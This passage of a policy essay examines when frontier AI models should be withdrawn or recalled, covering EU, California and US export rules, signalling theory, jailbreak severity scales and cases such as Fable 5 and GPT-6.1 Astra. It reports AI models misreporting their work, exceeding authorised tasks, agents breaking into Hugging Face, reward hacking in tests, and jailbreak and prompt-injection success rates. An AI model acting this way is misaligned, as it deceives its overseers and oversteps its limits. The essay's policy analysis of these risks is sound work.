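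The Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from those who already have it or disabling its use. Switching off a hosted model such as Fable 5 for existing customers would therefore be closer to a recall than a withdrawal. The Commission could not have used these powers in June because they took effect on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned.

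Article 93 does not make a rival's equivalent model a defence. A model belongs in the Act's most demanding category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so matching a leading rival can bring a model under stricter rules.

If misusers could immediately switch to a rival's equal model, a provider could still oppose a particular request by arguing that a withdrawal would burden its customers without reducing the risk. The Commission may act only where "necessary and appropriate", and EU law generally requires that a measure be suitable for its purpose. The Commission could reply that it intended to deal with the rival's model as well. Unlike a single developer, it can make the same request of several providers, which would avoid the competition-law obstacle to a joint withdrawal.

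Developers can also commit to withdrawing models under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that have signed its safety chapter agree to continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This is closer to a withdrawal rule than anything in OpenAI's two frameworks, although the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

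The Code does let a developer compare a new model with a reference model whose risks the developer has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant capability tests, presents no materially different dangers and has no known difference that would increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, so in practice it will usually choose one of its own models.

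Under the Code, a model needs less testing and paperwork if it qualifies as similar to a reference model that is acceptably safe. OpenAI, for example, uses this concept in its legal framework to decide when it can leave a model's safety report unchanged. A company could not use a poorly protected rival as a reference model to justify keeping its own model on sale. By contrast, the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce protection because another developer's model is dangerous.

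### California law and US export controls

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It does not count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. The law therefore accepts a marginal risk argument based on a textbook, but not one based on a competitor's model.

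US export law comes closest to recognising a rival's product as a reason to lift a restriction. The Commerce Department can assess "foreign availability" under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which means asking whether a product it controls for national security reasons is available from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If it is, the department can remove the control or grant a licence it would otherwise refuse. Congress declared in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that unilateral controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same items.

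Even when a product is available abroad, the President can keep an export control in place if removing it would harm national security, while the government tries to persuade other countries to restrict the product too. The law thus lets the government restrict its own exporters before other countries adopt matching restrictions.

No formal claim of foreign availability over Fable 5 appears to be public. Anthropic made a similar argument when it objected that other models could find the same flaws. But its most prominent example, GPT-5.5, comes from an American company and would not have counted as a foreign source, nor would Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Kimi K2.7, the Chinese open-weight model that Anthropic had also tested, would have been a better example.

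A claim based on Kimi would still have been open to dispute over what to compare. The department had applied its controls to the whole model, not just the few results in Amazon's report, so it could have asked whether any foreign model matched Fable 5 without its safeguards. Probably none did at building difficult exploits, since even GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests.

The procedure may also have been too slow to help, because the department has to gather evidence and consult other agencies, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Part 768 also might not apply to a letter addressed to a single company, especially one that used export law in a new way. A developer facing a similar order would probably do better to raise foreign availability in negotiations than in a formal claim.

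## What a withdrawal signals and what precedent it sets

A withdrawal that prevents little misuse may still lead customers and regulators to trust the developer more, or make it easier for a government to order the next one.

### When a withdrawal is a credible signal

Any developer can claim to be careful, so outsiders learn little from the claim alone. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can be more informative. His main example was education, which employers can treat as evidence of ability if less able people find it too costly to obtain. A withdrawal can similarly signal care if it costs less than a careful developer gains from being believed, but more than a careless developer would gain from the same belief.

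Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million to a careful developer, which can expect to keep it for years. It is worth only $40 million to a careless developer, whose next accident will probably destroy it. If a withdrawal costs both developers the same amount, three outcomes are possible:

| Cost of the withdrawal | Careful developer | Careless developer | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
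| $20 million | Withdraws | Withdraws | Nothing |
| $60 million | Withdraws | Keeps selling | Which developer is careful |
| $150 million | Keeps selling | Keeps selling | Nothing |

Good substitutes make the withdrawal more expensive. If customers have no alternative, most will wait, and a three-week withdrawal may cost the developer only the $20 million in sales it would have made in that time. If rivals sell comparable models, some customers will leave permanently, which might raise the cost to $60 million. Substitutes can therefore make the withdrawal a stronger signal, even though they also let misusers carry on elsewhere. This is true only up to a point, because if the loss reached $150 million, even the careful developer would keep its model on sale.

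Withdrawing a model is a weaker sign of caution when customers can switch to the developer's own older models, because the developer loses less revenue. Most of the programmers in Hua's study who kept crediting Claude after the Fable 5 shutdown used Opus 4.8, so Anthropic presumably kept much of their business. Retiring an old model costs even less, since its successor is already available and the developer no longer pays to run both. Careful and careless companies both retire old models, so doing so signals very little.

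Outsiders also need to be able to judge what a withdrawal costs the developer. Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 place a heavy load on Anthropic's infrastructure. Voluntarily withdrawing such a model would free computing capacity for other products, so outsiders could not be sure that safety was the reason.

Real companies are less predictable than those in the table, so a withdrawal usually changes the probability that a developer is careful without making it certain either way. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. They expect a careful developer to withdraw a model in a given situation 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. If the developer withdraws the model, the probability that it is careful rises from 50% to 75%. If a government orders the withdrawal and both kinds of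 developer would obey, the probability stays at 50%.

The Fable 5 order is therefore better evidence about the US government than about Anthropic. The administration accepted public criticism and disruption to a leading American company in order to stop one model. Other developers could reasonably conclude that the government might stop their models too.

### Four indirect effects

A withdrawal can affect other people's decisions in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence.

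- It can inform others of a danger. Rivals and defenders learn what to look for if the developer explains what went wrong. The quality of the explanation matters more here than the cost of the withdrawal.
- It can show that the developer keeps its commitments. This requires a public promise, made beforehand, that outsiders can compare with what the developer did. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 left one fewer promise to check.
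- It can make it easier for rivals to follow. A company that wants to be more careful may find it easier to persuade its investors once a competitor has acted.
- It can set a legal or political precedent, so that people treat a similar step as normal or lawful the next time.

Competition may work against the third effect. If four of five developers withdraw their models, the fifth can sell to all of their customers, so it has more to lose by joining them. A withdrawal makes it easier for others to follow only if the change in expectations outweighs the incentive to keep selling.

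No leading developer has clearly tested these effects by voluntarily withdrawing a widely used model for safety reasons. In the closest voluntary cases, developers withheld a model from release, which is usually a weaker signal because nobody loses a product they were using. Outsiders often can't test a withheld model, so they have to trust the developer's account of how good or dangerous it was.

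### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released only a small version at first because it was concerned that people could use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

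Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he explained that he did not consider GPT-2 dangerous but did not want to undermine a habit of caution that might matter for later models. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

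Leahy gave OpenAI's example as a reason for his decision, which is good evidence that withholding a model can influence someone else's choice. His restraint had little direct effect, since a comparable model was available within weeks. OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2 and received a lot of publicity, so it did not give up very much by delaying the release, which made the delay a weaker signal.

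It is also hard to tell whether the caution was necessary. If OpenAI had released the full model in February and nothing had happened, the concern would have looked mistaken. Because it waited, the lack of misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare. The small amount of misuse after November favours the first explanation.

### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

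Anthropic gave up more when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, because it already had paying customers who would have bought access. It also explained the danger and gave selected companies the model so they could fix their software. This makes the case a fairly clear example of informing others.

There is less evidence that the restriction led rivals to follow. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale soon afterwards, though the company may have thought that a model weaker at building exploits did not need the same restriction.

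Google took a similar step on 30 September, when it released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts. The AFP report *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, published by Arab News, said this mirrored Anthropic's approach. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to collect testers' feedback before making the model widely available.

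The order of events does not show that Google copied Anthropic. Since June, the US government had set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models, and Google was giving it early access to Argon. The day before, Google's chief executive had attended the signing of a White House accord on AI risks. If Argon was as capable as Google claimed, the company might have restricted it regardless. Arab News reports Google's claim that early testers had found a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed.

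Google published more about its reasoning in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the model's safety. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) covers possible misuse, independent testing and Fairwind, Google's trusted-access programme. Other developers can learn more from documents like these than from the restriction alone.

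### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

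These are model-specific risks, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month.

The decision hurt OpenAI commercially, though only to a limited extent. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, while competing with Anthropic for business customers. However, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and was preparing more. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists its price as 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra.

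The decision is only moderate evidence of care, because a careless company might have made the same choice. An AI agent that ignores the limits of its task and misreports its work is a poor product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, presented the decision as applying a high standard for models that reach users, but outsiders could not easily check this. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations that the report did not identify. If OpenAI had published the tests and the required scores in advance, the decision would have been much better evidence that it keeps its commitments.

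Later test results are consistent with OpenAI having used the time well. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit loopholes to score well on a task without completing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, published in December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. But GPT-6.1 Astra has no comparable published result, and the test does not directly measure whether a model stays within its authorised task.

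### The pledges of September 2026

The best recent evidence of one developer following another is an exchange about outside oversight. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed controlling the pace of AI development through outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

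Altman was replying to Amodei's proposal, so his response is better evidence of influence than two similar product decisions made months apart. One company's public commitment apparently made it easier for its main rival to make the same one.

The pledge does not show that a withdrawal would have the same effect. Neither company had to give up a product or revenue to make it, and once both had made it, neither was at a disadvantage. A developer that takes a model offline loses sales immediately, while its rival can gain by doing nothing. Promises are also a weak signal until the evaluators have started work and can report what they find.

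However, embedded evaluators could make later withdrawals more credible. If they could confirm that a model had a serious fault, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the developer's account.

### What followed the Fable 5 order

The Fable 5 order is more informative about precedent than about signalling. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called it the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model. The precedent is mainly political, because a Commerce Department letter does not bind the courts and Anthropic and the government resolved the matter by negotiation. The government showed that it could get a model taken offline within hours, and a large developer complied even though it disagreed.

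OpenAI's next release was the first to be affected. At the beginning of July, GPT-5.6 was available only as a preview for 20 approved organisations. Techzine gave differing accounts of who was responsible. Its earlier article, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, described OpenAI as holding the models back, seemingly because the treatment of Fable 5 had frightened the company. Techzine later reported that the US government had blocked the wider release, which the publication expected on 9 July. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company that has just seen a rival's product shut down is likely to take an informal government request seriously.

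The government later asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed the assessment framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish it. The columnist thought the government had few developed tests to keep secret and the main benefit was advance notice of what new models could do.

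The Fable 5 order may not have caused this policy. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, ten days before Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach. The shutdown probably made developers more willing to cooperate, but the government had already planned some form of early testing.

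Anthropic made concessions when the government lifted the order. It promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

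### Would the same standard stop every new model?

Anthropic had warned that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would happen if a government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That was a broader failure than the one Anthropic said Amazon had found in Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 was still on sale in June.

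New models kept coming out, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. This does not disprove Anthropic's warning, because the government does not seem to have applied the standard consistently. An official had argued that models below the level of Mythos were not national security threats. If that was the government's view, its standard depended on capability, and a minor jailbreak might still justify shutting down an exceptionally capable model.

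CNAS recommended a standing process to make such decisions more predictable. Government specialists would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess its severity and choose a proportionate response. The options range from repairing the safeguard or checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Independent tests on rival models would also have been better evidence about Fable 5 than Anthropic's own tests.

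### The jailbreak severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a fuller draft of the scale for rating jailbreaks that it had proposed when Fable 5 returned. Assessors add up the scores on its four criteria to reach a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because several jailbreaks work together, but they cannot lower it.

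Capability gain, or how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, matters most because scoring stops if it is zero. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how this score can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same result would score zero today because every standard scanning tool can detect Log4Shell.

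The draft effectively turns Anthropic's argument from June into a rule. If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would be at level 0. Officials who worried about what else it might unlock would need to find evidence of a wider effect or persuade assessors to raise the level.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, released a similar scale in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale scores four comparable criteria from 0 to 3, and that capability gain limits how high or low the overall rating can go. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on this version in the meantime. It also stressed that a score of zero does not mean developers can ignore a jailbreak.

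A baseline that moves with the available alternatives suits a decision about one model, but those alternatives can include models with weaker safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. It would score zero because illegal services and less protected models already offer this help. One careless developer could therefore lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in every other company's models. The Forum described this "risk creep" in 2025.

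### How signals and precedents can do harm

Unnecessary withdrawals make later warnings less believable. Suppose developers receive 200 jailbreak reports in a year, of which four are dangerous. An assessment identifies all four but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 196. If the government orders a withdrawal for every flagged report, about 20 of the 24 withdrawals will be unnecessary. Customers would soon have good reason to assume that the next one was unnecessary too. If the assessment wrongly flagged only 1%, about two of the six withdrawals would be unnecessary.

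By withdrawing a model, a government can also discourage developers from disclosing dangers. Anthropic had described the Mythos models as unusually dangerous, and Techzine suggests that the administration then treated them that way. A developer that expects a warning to lead to a shutdown may say less about its next model's dangers or test it less thoroughly. A predictable process with moderate responses to minor faults would make this less likely.

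A sudden withdrawal may lead customers to look for suppliers that no government can switch off. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the suspension of Fable 5 prompted discussion of open-source models and AI sovereignty (a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers). If many customers moved to open-weight models, later withdrawals of closed models would affect fewer people. So far, the evidence is more of discussion than of customers switching.

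The government's rules could encourage the same shift. Semafor cites a report that the vetting would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. The exemption makes sense if cheaper models are less capable, but it would give customers who want to avoid delays and sudden shutdowns a reason to prefer an exempt or foreign model.

Suppliers differ greatly in how well they protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers ran the same attacks against four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers tried to take control of models by hiding instructions in material the models were processing. iAfrica reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the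 time against an open model from Nvidia.

If customers permanently move to a less careful supplier, the added harm could outweigh the benefit of a short withdrawal. In a hypothetical example, a three-week withdrawal prevents 20 harms, but customers permanently move 50,000 tasks a month to a rival. The withdrawn model causes harm once in 100,000 tasks and the rival's model once in 10,000. The move therefore adds 4.5 harms a month, which cancels out the benefit in less than five months.

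Customers may equally well move to a careful rival. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results in Gray Swan's test of whether models cheat to score well, so a customer that switched between the two developers would probably not increase the risk of cheating by the model much. Switching to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed Google model that cheated in 62.8% of cases, might increase it a lot.
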